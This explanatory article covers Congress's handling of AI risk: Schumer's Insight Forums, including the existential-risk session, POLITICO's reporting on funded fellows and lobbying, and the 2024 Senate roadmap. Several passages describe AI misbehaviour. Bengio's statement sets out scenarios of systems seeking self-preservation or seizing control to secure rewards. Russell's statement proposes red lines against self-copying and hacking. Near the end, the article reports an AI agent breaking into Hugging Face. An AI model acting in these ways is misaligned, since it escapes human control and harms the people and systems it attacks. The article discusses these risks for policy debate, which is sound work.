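# POLITICO's coverage of Congress on AI: Schumer's Insight Forums, the Senate roadmap and the frontier AI bills

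## What happened at the Insight Forums, and what was said about existential risk?

The AI Insight Forums were nine private meetings, held between 13 September and 6 December 2023, at which United States senators heard from invited experts on artificial intelligence (AI). Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the Senate majority leader, convened them with two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, and a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. These four senators, known as the Senate AI Working Group, published a policy roadmap in May 2024. One of the forums dealt with the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. While the forums were under way, POLITICO, a news organisation that covers Washington politics, was asking who paid for the AI advice reaching Congress.

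In this debate, existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. A person's estimate of that probability is half-jokingly called their p(doom). It has no agreed time horizon or method, so two people who give the same figure may mean different things. Most of the extinction scenarios concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or surpass people at most intellectual work. Frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, had not reached that level in 2023.

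### Schumer's plan

Schumer set out his approach on 21 June 2023 in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS 2023). The first half presented a set of policy aims he called the SAFE Innovation Framework. Innovation was to be the "North Star", and the letters stood for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. Security covered hostile uses of AI and the livelihoods of workers. Accountability covered matters such as biased hiring and the property of artists and inventors. Foundations meant democratic institutions, above all elections, and explainability meant that users should be able to learn in simple terms why a system gave a particular answer. Schumer listed "being unable to manage this technology altogether" among the dangers, but he attached no agency, threshold or penalty to any of the four aims.

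The second half concerned procedure. In an ordinary hearing, witnesses read opening statements and each senator then asks questions for five minutes, often on unrelated points. Schumer argued that AI would have become something new before Congress could act on what it learned that way, and that senators had little legislative history to draw on. He wanted developers, critics, union leaders and security experts to argue with each other around one table. He also said that the forums would not replace hearings and that the committees would still write the bills. The forums therefore could not draft or amend bills, and their effect depended on what committee chairs did afterwards.

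### The first forum

The opening session on 13 September lasted most of a day and drew far more attention than any that followed. VentureBeat's list of 22 participants included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk, Bill Gates, and the heads of the AFL-CIO union federation, the Writers Guild and several civil rights groups. Schumer counted over 60 senators in the room. Gabby Miller, who followed the whole series for the website Tech Policy Press, put the figure at more than 65, about two-thirds of the Senate. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reports that the organisers did not let senators ask questions.

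Each participant had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion. According to attendees cited in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023), Musk and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt raised existential risks, Zuckerberg talked about open-source models, and Gates talked about feeding the hungry. Musk told reporters that the important thing was to have "a referee". Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley and the only academic on the panel, said she had tried to draw attention to harms already occurring.

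Schumer then asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, he said that everyone raised their hands, which he took as a message that Congress had to try to act. He also said that one participant had called for $32 billion for "transformational innovation", a figure that later appeared in the roadmap.

The unanimous show of hands is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. A person could raise a hand in good faith while wanting only a disclaimer on AI-generated campaign advertisements, as Senator Amy Klobuchar had proposed, or while wanting a federal authority to license high-risk systems, as Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed days earlier. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, spoke against licences in the same meeting, while other companies favoured them. The Hill's *Tech CEOs, senators talk risks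 of AI, need for ‘safeguards’* (2023) described no clear consensus on how to regulate AI or which agency should do it. The question did not distinguish between extinction and biased hiring software as reasons for regulating. It would also have been hard for an executive to keep a hand down in front of the majority leader and most of the Senate.

Eight more forums followed over twelve weeks. The dates, subjects and numbers of participants below come from Miller's tracker.

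| Forum | Date in 2023 | Subject | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Opening session | 22 |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
| 4 | 1 November | "High impact" uses, such as finance and health | 16 |
| 5 | 8 November | Democracy and elections | 18 |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
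| 8 | 6 December | Risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 |

Technology executives made up around sixty percent of the first panel, but later panels were more mixed. Of the 108 participants in the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (where Miller counted unions and think tanks) and 14 from universities.

### The eighth forum

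Existential risk had its own session on the morning of 6 December, titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, gave the first hour to long-term risks and the second to possible solutions. He said the goal was "not to cause panic" but to consider what guardrails, "if any", Congress should set. He mentioned engineered pathogens, the pause in AI development that a group of scientists and executives had called for that spring, and the question of whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed down.

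Apart from the four hosts, Miller listed only two senators who came for any part of the forum, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla. That was a much lower turnout than in September. But more guests and congressional staff attended than usual, so the ideas may well have reached other offices.

Schumer began by asking everyone for their p(doom), according to people in the room cited in Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*. One of them called it "kind of surreal" and said people gave widely varying answers or declined to answer. Schumer confirmed to Axios that the topic had come up but would not give his own number. In Miller's fuller account, Schumer also asked for a "p(hope)" and allowed thirty seconds or less for both.

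Three participants told Miller how they had responded. Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, gave a figure in the double digits. He did not think precision mattered, because he considered the odds of a coin flip, two heads in a row and Russian roulette all unacceptable. Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, gave no number and placed the risk in the same range as other hypothetical, unproven dangers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question, saying that people will decide what happens with AI, unlike the weather.

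Russell also said that several participants had answered zero, and that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest. His remark resembles POLITICO's line of inquiry, except that he suspected industry money behind the denial of risk. This is one participant's recollection, from a man who had signed the call for a pause, and there is no published list of answers to check it against. The written statements support him only in part. Two investors on the panel dismissed the danger in theirs, but the two representatives of leading AI laboratories, whose employers had as much money at stake as anyone, wrote about catastrophic risk as a serious problem.

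Afterwards Schumer said that some participants were less alarmed about catastrophe than he had expected. In *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, attendees told the Washington Examiner that participants were clearly divided over the extent of the risk, with some convinced that AGI posed an existential threat and others doubtful that it would arrive soon. Young told the newspaper that there were many gradations between doomsday and safety and that Congress needed a way to measure them. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer listed four points he thought everyone could agree on. The last was that alignment research is key to reducing existential risk and that the federal government should help it along, but anyone who had answered zero two hours earlier is unlikely to have agreed that there was an existential risk to reduce.

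### What the participants put in writing

The organisers asked each participant to submit a statement of up to five pages before the event. These statements show the disagreement more precisely than the p(doom) figures do.

Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that developers will probably soon build systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and that progress will not stop at the human level. He said engineers "grow" modern AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody understands how they work or can reliably direct what they pursue. Humans would therefore lose control, he argued, if systems more capable than humanity had aims that nobody chose. He concluded that human extinction is the most likely result of building such AI before solving alignment, though he did not think the systems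 of 2023 posed that threat. This conclusion is compatible with a p(doom) well below certainty because people might still solve alignment or decide not to build such AI.

He wanted a new federal office with the power to license frontier development. Until it existed, companies would have to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the new AI Safety Institute in the Department of Commerce, which could halt development in a national security emergency. Congress could also make rigorous evaluation part of developers' duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. He proposed a registry of advanced AI chips, which governments could control because they are hard to obtain. He also proposed an international coalition whose members would commit not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

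Omaar's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* defined existential risk in much the same way, as any harm that would annihilate humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. She described three routes to it: accidents, deliberate misuse, and disruption of a wider balance such as nuclear deterrence. But she doubted the alarm. Talk of "God-like AI" reminded her of the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. It did not, and halting physics to avoid the possibility would have been a mistake. She added that the absence of catastrophe was no reason to ignore risk, and that policymakers could not know which group of experts was right.

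She therefore asked for an early-warning body, modelled on the institute that searches for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would agree on a definition of AGI, develop tests for it, announce it if it ever arrived and plan the response. Companies would take part voluntarily. The proposal would not slow developers down before AGI existed, and Bourgon thinks waiting until then is too late.

The collider comparison is reassuring only to the extent that scientists understand AI as well as they understood the collider. Physicists could examine the black-hole worry with established theory, but Omaar herself weakened the analogy by describing research on AI safety and alignment as "still nascent", far behind the science of climate change. She was explaining why an international scientific panel on AI might reach only a brittle consensus. Russell made a related complaint to Miller that many people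 in the room said there was no risk, and nobody claimed to know how to control a system more capable than its makers.

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, was less certain of disaster than Bourgon but worried about more ways it could happen. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, considered catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". A person might instruct a powerful system to preserve itself at all costs. A system trained with rewards might come to treat the reward as its goal and take control to secure it. Organisations might gradually hand over decisions because their competitors had done so. Even a perfectly obedient system could help a small group dominate everyone else.

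Bengio's main request was that developers be required to prove a potentially catastrophic model safe before fully training or deploying it, as drug companies must with a new medicine. He wanted governments to register the largest systems, using the amount of computation in training as a rough proxy for danger, and a regulator to have the power to shut systems down. He also wanted several publicly funded, nonprofit laboratories in different democracies, so that no single system would be far more powerful than the rest. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, placed the same burden of proof on developers and proposed some minimum "red lines", including that a system must not copy itself or break into other computers.

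The laboratories asked for much less, although they considered the danger real. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023), writing for Anthropic, saw no imminent concern in existing systems but argued for preparing because systems nearly as intelligent as their designers may be hard to steer, and because rapid progress would upset employment and the balance of power. Most of his paper describes Anthropic's research and its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment to stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous, which he offered as a prototype for possible regulation later. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, Mądry (2023) described OpenAI's team for tracking catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and did not request any law.

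The two investors saw fear of AI catastrophe as the problem. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, put "AI Doomerism" first among the technological risks of the age. He argued that licensing would protect large incumbents from start-ups, that limits on open-source models would harm security and academic research, and that the United States would lose ground to China if it slowed down. Andrew Ng, who runs the investment firm AI Fund, wrote of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023).

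### The dispute over closed doors

Critics objected to secrecy before Schumer announced the forums. On 6 June 2023 Schumer (2023) wrote to colleagues to announce three briefings on AI for senators only. Nine days later the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, and the youth organisation Encode Justice wrote to him that Congress should do its work in the open, hold public hearings and publish whatever risks senators had identified. Their letter was about the briefings, but the complaint applied equally to the forums, and others soon repeated it. Hawley stayed away from the first forum, calling it a "giant cocktail party for big tech".

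Young answered that the format let senators explore many subjects in depth while the committees kept control of legislation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor and former White House adviser who took part in the second forum, told VentureBeat that people speak more directly in private but cannot then be held to what they said.

Schumer's office published the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, which contains papers from Schumer and 15 of the 17 participants. Those missing are Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO's technology institute and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University. The page misleadingly presents the papers as "statements made at the forum". Participants submitted them in advance, and the official copy of Bourgon (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, is dated 29 November, a week before the meeting.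 The papers are a good record of positions, probably better than three minutes of speech would have been, but they don't include any senators' questions or any replies.

That gap matters for at least one factual claim. Casado wrote that recent advances had "solved" the black-box problem, meaning that researchers could now explain how AI models reach their conclusions. Kaplan, whose company was working on this, called it "a very difficult problem", and Russell wrote that the internal workings of such models remained a mystery. All three men attended, but nobody outside the room can tell whether anyone questioned them about the disagreement. The transcript of a public hearing would have shown this. Casado also warned about incumbents. Attendees told Miller that participants quickly dismissed the theory that safety warnings serve to shut out competitors, but the published papers contain no reply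 to it.

CAIDP's leaders returned to the subject after the 2026 midterm elections, when a new Democratic majority was about to choose its leader. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) correctly wrote that the Senate had released no comprehensive record of the deliberations. They also argued that secrecy had helped to sink the AI bills of Schumer's time as majority leader, because the press and public never understood the proposals or the need for them. This is much harder to accept. Open forums would have left a better record, but there is little reason to think they would have produced the votes to pass the bills. The Senate's commerce and judiciary committees both held hearings on AI the day before the first forum, and Altman had testified publicly in the spring. Congress had also failed to regulate social media after years of public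 hearings.

Private sessions on AI have continued, and not only under Schumer. In September 2026, Schumer sought a classified briefing for all senators on the Trump administration's testing of powerful models, its limits on technology transfer to China and its preparations for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, planned a private bipartisan briefing on the dangers of AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that the speakers were to include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, a physicist who had sat on the panel of the second Insight Forum.

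## How did POLITICO explain who was shaping Congress's view of AI risk?

Experts made their case to senators behind closed doors, but reporters could still find out who was paying the people around those senators. Brendan Bordelon, who covers technology lobbying for POLITICO, began investigating the nonprofits that warn of AI catastrophe and the foundation behind many of them in late 2023, according to *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. We found no usable outside account of POLITICO's daily coverage of the forums.

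Three of POLITICO's investigations, published between October 2023 and May 2024, explain Congress's behaviour in different ways. In the first, POLITICO reported that donors worried about AI were steering lawmakers' attention towards distant dangers. By the third, it was reporting that technology companies were persuading lawmakers that those dangers were exaggerated.

### Fellows in Senate offices

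On 13 October 2023, a month after the first forum, POLITICO reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, was the main backer of AI safety work and of effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it fear an AI catastrophe.

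Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, relayed POLITICO's evidence, which consisted largely of where funded fellows had been placed in government. Heinrich, Rounds and Young, three of the four senators who ran the forums, each had a funded fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for high-risk AI, and his fellow came directly from a job at OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees involved in AI rules. The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress and the executive branch.

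POLITICO tied the fellows to a network that wanted Washington to concentrate on long-term risks. Critics feared that Congress would then neglect more immediate rules that could "tie the hands of tech firms". Their suspicion was also partly commercial, because Open Philanthropy had been an early backer of OpenAI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* also mentioned that backing.

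Much of the argument was about whom licences would hurt. Levine, replying for Open Philanthropy, wrote that rules for frontier models would burden companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and spare start-ups that build less dangerous systems. Venkatasubramanian, the Brown professor who took part in the second forum, thought that limits on who may work on "risky" AI would favour today's leaders. *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes from both replies, and one commenter complained that POLITICO had let Levine's point be dismissed without an argument. Both men could be right, because a size threshold protects a small company only until it tries to train a model to compete with OpenAI's. How serious an obstacle the licence then becomes depends on what it costs compared with the training.

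The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that runs the fellowship, denied having an agenda. It has said that the programme is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", that it does not screen applicants for ideology and that host offices decide what fellows work on. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, from late 2025, partly supports this. Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. But Moskovitz's organisations gave Horizon $2.9 million to start up and a further $11.8 million in 2023.

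Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies in which their funder has a stake. Horizon's denial does not really answer this objection, because such a conflict can exist even if the funder gives no instructions. A fellowship financed by people who fear AI catastrophe may also attract applicants who share that fear, even if nobody screens for it.

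POLITICO had good evidence of who paid the fellows. Whether the money changed a decision and whether the warnings about AI are true are separate questions. The funding was hardly a secret, although Lazzaro described the influence as covert. Open Philanthropy had published a list of the first 15 fellows in its own technology policy programme, who worked on AI or biosecurity.

Showing that the money changed a decision would take much more evidence, such as drafts of a bill from before and after a fellow worked on it. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of foreign ones. Many effective altruists favour restricting chip exports to China, but so do many national security hawks with no connection to the movement. The Washington Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped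 to shape the bill and got no reply, so the fellow may have influenced it a great deal or not at all.

Whether AI could cause a catastrophe depends on how AI systems behave, so payroll records cannot settle the question. A funder's interest is a good reason to check a claim more carefully, and so is the interest of the investors who told the eighth forum that the danger was hype.

The forums give only weak support to POLITICO's October explanation. One of the nine sessions was on catastrophic risk, and two senators besides the hosts attended it. If the fellows had controlled the agenda of Heinrich, Rounds and Young, we would expect more such sessions and perhaps a higher turnout. But without the fellows, there might have been no such session at all.

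### Two nonprofits and the question of scale

In February 2024 POLITICO's coverage moved from staff to registered lobbyists. Schonauer (2024), in *Trending*, summarised its claim that two nonprofits funded by technology billionaires were now lobbying Washington directly about the risk of extinction, and that many critics saw their effort as a smokescreen to head off regulation and competition. The nonprofits were the Center for AI Policy and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that Open Philanthropy also funded. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* had reported in autumn 2023 that the Center for AI Safety had registered its first federal lobbyist.

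The smokescreen theory can sound contradictory, because in it companies use safety groups both to avoid regulation and to obtain it. In a coherent version, large AI companies would accept licences they can afford if Congress then left alone issues such as copyright and biased software. A billionaire's donation to a nonprofit does not establish that the companies had this motive. Establishing it would require evidence that they directed these groups, or that the groups worked against rules on present harms.

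Each group spent only about $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023, according to POLITICO reporting cited in The Technoskeptic's *Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, a polemic in a magazine critical of the technology industry. The magazine accused POLITICO of scrutinising the side that spent less and ignoring the side that spent more. It annualised the quarterly figures to $800,000 and added about $150,000 for the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI catastrophe. It compared the total, just under $1 million, with the $957 million the other side spent in 2023. Even if only a fifth of that concerned AI, the magazine argued, the safety groups' opponents were outspending them by 200 to one.

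The $957 million figure is unsuitable for that comparison because it covers lobbying on all subjects by every group that lobbied on AI in 2023, according to Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*. The one-fifth share is a guess. Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, reported that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft had each spent over $10 million on lobbying, but that the share devoted to AI was unknown. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) gives a more useful figure, a record $130 million spent on AI lobbying in 2025. If 2025 was the record, the total for 2023 must have been lower, and the ratio on that measure was below about 140 to one. The complaint still holds, because that ratio is extremely lopsided.

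It looks weaker when the two nonprofits are compared with a single AI developer. OpenAI spent $380,000 on lobbying in 2023, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*. Each nonprofit was spending $100,000 a quarter, which is about the same rate. OpenAI then roughly tripled its spending in 2024, and Microsoft, one of its major backers, was spending far more on lobbying of all kinds.

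POLITICO had already covered corporate funding in December 2023, just before the last forums, when it reported on another group of congressional AI fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science ran that group with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The article's opening, quoted in a thread on the web forum belfry.rip, presented these fellows as one example of the growing influence of outside-funded staff on technology policy. The Technoskeptic's criticism about proportion is fair for the February article, but not for POLITICO's coverage as a whole.

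### The industry campaign and Ted Lieu

By May 2024 POLITICO was describing a newer and richer network, a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta that also included Nvidia, smaller AI start-ups, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Its members argued that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that America would lose its lead to China under strict safety rules. POLITICO reported that the campaign had already led key lawmakers to tone down their more worried statements.

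The evidence for that effect came mostly from lawmakers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chaired the House's bipartisan AI task force, had talked with IBM and its allies for months. He called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" and said that more of his colleagues now doubted whether advanced models were so dangerous. Young said that the more people learned about AI models, the more comfortable they were with the steps the government had already taken. His remark fits poorly with the October explanation, because he had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow in his office and still wasn't asking for strict new rules.

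The Associated Press found a similar campaign later in 2024. Its story, which ABC News ran as *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, reported that industry lobbyists used slides and briefing papers to explain the technology to members and staff. Most of them wanted to convince Washington that fears about AI were overblown and that the United States should not copy the European Union's new AI law. Lawmakers and lobbyists attributed the lack of movement on AI bills to this campaign, though lobbyists have a reason to claim success. Craig Albright of the Software Alliance said lobbyists were "pushing on an open door", meaning that members wanted to be educated. Such members may not have held firm views to begin with. Varun Krovi, the lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, praised the same method because it builds trust without asking anyone to support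 or oppose a bill.

This makes industry influence plausible but doesn't measure it. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture, in which industry influence produces policy that harms the public interest. Such interviews can identify how industry might influence policy, but not how often that influence changed a decision.

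POLITICO reported that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree who co-chaired the task force with Obernolte, was "freaked out" by frontier models in 2023 and called for regulation. A year later, he wanted to know "what is the threat or the harm" before he would legislate on the models.

The change is real but smaller than this contrast suggests. In *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out*, the New York Times essay that made the phrase known, Lieu (2023) worried about AI left "unchecked and unregulated". The opening paragraph, which he had ChatGPT write and which he said reflected his views, mentioned autonomous weapons and devastating cyberattacks. But the harms he discussed in his own words were a crash involving a Tesla on automated driving, radicalisation through social media, and facial recognition that misidentifies people with darker skin. He wanted a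 federal agency for AI but thought Congress would never pass one straight away, so he proposed a commission to advise on its design and on which kinds of AI to regulate. That summer he told TIME that AI would become "a supersonic jet engine in a few years, with a personality". He was clearly alarmed, but lobbyists did not talk him out of a law on frontier models, because he had not committed to one.

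Lieu's later record fits his own explanation at least as well as POLITICO's. In Axios' *Rep. Ted Lieu's AI plans* (2024), published that September, he argued that private companies would do little safety research because it makes little money. In a July 2026 interview, reproduced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026), he said he was "still freaked out by AI". Eight days later he introduced a bill to require a means of shutting down the most powerful systems. The danger was "no longer theoretical", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Lieu had asked for a concrete harm in 2024, and OpenAI had disclosed one two days before he introduced the bill. An agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Broadband Breakfast's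 *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) recounts.

Obernolte also changed his position. On the same day, he introduced a frontier AI bill that he said would protect Americans from "catastrophic risk", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Both men came to support legislation after a year of record AI lobbying, which suggests that industry pressure alone did not decide their views, though it may have influenced what they were willing to propose. Obernolte's bill, as introduced, would also stop states from imposing certain obligations on AI developers, and corporate lobbyists had been working to block state rules.

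### What the lobbying counts can show

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, tried to measure the balance of influence in *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026). The group searched lobbying disclosures filed with the House for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms, and counted each person whose filings matched at least once in a year.

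| Year | Lobbyists on AI issues | All federal lobbyists | Share on AI issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | 12,663 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 12,913 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 13,028 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 13,699 | 26% |

A match is weak evidence of how much somebody worked on AI. A lobbyist who raised it once for a hospital chain counts the same as one who worked on nothing else. Axios's *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) described how health care, finance and defence groups suddenly had to take positions on AI, and many of them presumably cared more about their own use of it than about the control of frontier models. Filings also don't have to include which side a client took, so the totals include people lobbying for stricter rules. Some of the growth after 2022 may have come from clients writing "AI" where they had once written "software" or "automation". But Tanglis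 and O'Grady point out that the search also misses relevant work described in other words, such as lobbying for data centres filed under "energy infrastructure".

The breakdown by type of client is more informative. Because several clients may hire the same lobbyist, Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings in 2025, or 82 percent. The other 18 percent included unions, universities and advocacy groups, so organisations concerned with extinction can have made up only part of it. Four members of the campaign that POLITICO described in May 2024 had 166 pairings between them: Meta 55, Andreessen Horowitz 42, IBM 41 and Nvidia 28.

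Companies already dominated AI lobbying when POLITICO was writing about safety donors. Public Citizen's earlier study, which used a slightly different method, attributed 85 percent of the lobbyists hired to work on AI in 2023 to corporate interests. The change by May 2024 was probably that more companies were arguing about catastrophic risk and that POLITICO had started to look at them. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbyists "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but counting lobbyists cannot show that Congress would have acted without the surge.

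The count also leaves out congressional fellows, whom POLITICO examined first, because they do not register as lobbyists. One fellow in Young's office may have had more of the senator's attention than most of the 91 people who lobbied on AI for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in 2025.

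## What did the Senate roadmap recommend, and what did it leave out?

On 15 May 2024, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a set of recommendations mostly for the Senate's own committees. It contains no bill, and neither committees nor companies had to follow it. The group's four members, Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young, wrote that they had identified areas of consensus and that the result was not "an exhaustive menu of policy proposals". An idea may therefore be missing because one of the four opposed it.

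The recommendations fill 16 of the 31 pages, and most of the rest lists the forums' participants and summarises their discussions. The recommendations start with innovation, which gets over four pages, then cover the workforce, "high impact" uses (such as health care and finance), elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, AI risks, and national security. The chapter on AI risks is only about a page long, but some of the passages that matter most for frontier models are in the national security chapter.

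### How firm the recommendations were

The senators' verbs show how much they had agreed on.

| Wording | Example | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| "Supports" | A comprehensive federal data privacy law | Which bill to pass |
| "Develop legislation" | Protections against AI-generated child sexual abuse material | What the law would say, and whether a committee would write it |
| "Consider legislation" | A ban on social scoring, the rating of citizens by their behaviour | Whether to have a ban |
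| "Consider whether there is a need" | Clearer standards of liability when AI harms consumers | Whether existing law is inadequate |
| "Acknowledges" | That "some have concerns" about AI's unequal effects on different groups | Whether to do anything |

Axios reported that Schumer declined to endorse the American Privacy Rights Act, the leading privacy bill at the time.

The senators were firmer about existing law, writing that consumer protection and civil rights laws need to apply to AI and that regulators should have access to the information they need to enforce them. They added that an opaque automated system "may be unacceptable" where a law requires a clear understanding of how the system works. But they left it to the committees to find and fill any gaps.

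The Senate roadmap also cited six pending bills, in whole or in part. Three concerned computing resources for researchers or prize competitions. The others dealt with small-business loans for software, statistics on automation and jobs, and a review of gaps in financial regulation. None of the cited provisions would have placed a duty on frontier model developers.

### The $32 billion

The spending proposal was the most concrete part of the roadmap. The senators encouraged the executive branch and the Senate Appropriations Committee to reach at least $32 billion per year for non-defence AI innovation "as soon as possible". The Associated Press story *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* (Jalonick, 2024) gave this as a total for the next three years, but the roadmap's figure is annual. The mistake may have come from a three-year schedule mentioned in the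 roadmap's appendix: $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025, and $32 billion in 2026 and every year after that. Spending over those three years would have totalled $56 billion.

The schedule came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body led by Eric Schmidt, which issued its final report in 2021. Schmidt later took part in the first and ninth forums. According to the roadmap, everyone at the second forum agreed that the government should spend at least as much as the commission had recommended.

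*Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024) reports that the commission had estimated federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $1 billion in fiscal year 2020. By 2023 the figure was about $3 billion, but only $1.8 billion of that went to work with AI as its core focus. Reaching $32 billion therefore meant a more than tenfold increase while Congress had capped spending for two years, so the senators proposed emergency appropriations. Schumer expected to need roughly another $32 billion for defence.

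Much of the money would have gone to things only loosely connected with AI models, such as regional technology hubs, semiconductor research, cybersecurity for local elections and a backlog of building work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some would have gone to safety work, such as NIST's facilities for testing AI and the AI Safety Institute. The senators justified the total mainly by citing competition with China. Schumer spoke of "surge emergency funding to cement America's dominance in AI", and Rounds said that China was spending "probably about 10 times more", according to Insurance Journal's *US Senators Unveil AI Policy Roadmap, Seek Government Funding Boost* (2024).

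The increase did not happen. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* put non-defence AI research spending at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, about a fifth of the commission's target for that year and barely more than in 2023.

### The passages on long-term risk

The roadmap mentions existential risk, although Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* reported that it made no mention of extinction risks. In the introduction, the senators listed "potential doomsday scenarios" among the dangers that had led them to form the group. In their summary of the eighth forum, they wrote that participants "varied substantially" in their concern about catastrophic and existential risks. Neither passage is a recommendation, and the roadmap does not use the word "extinction". The senators had also by then renamed the eighth forum "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

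The roadmap encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that "cannot meet industry standards". That would leave the industry to write the standards and each company to judge whether it had met them. The roadmap also recommended that committees support better testing methods, including commercial audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

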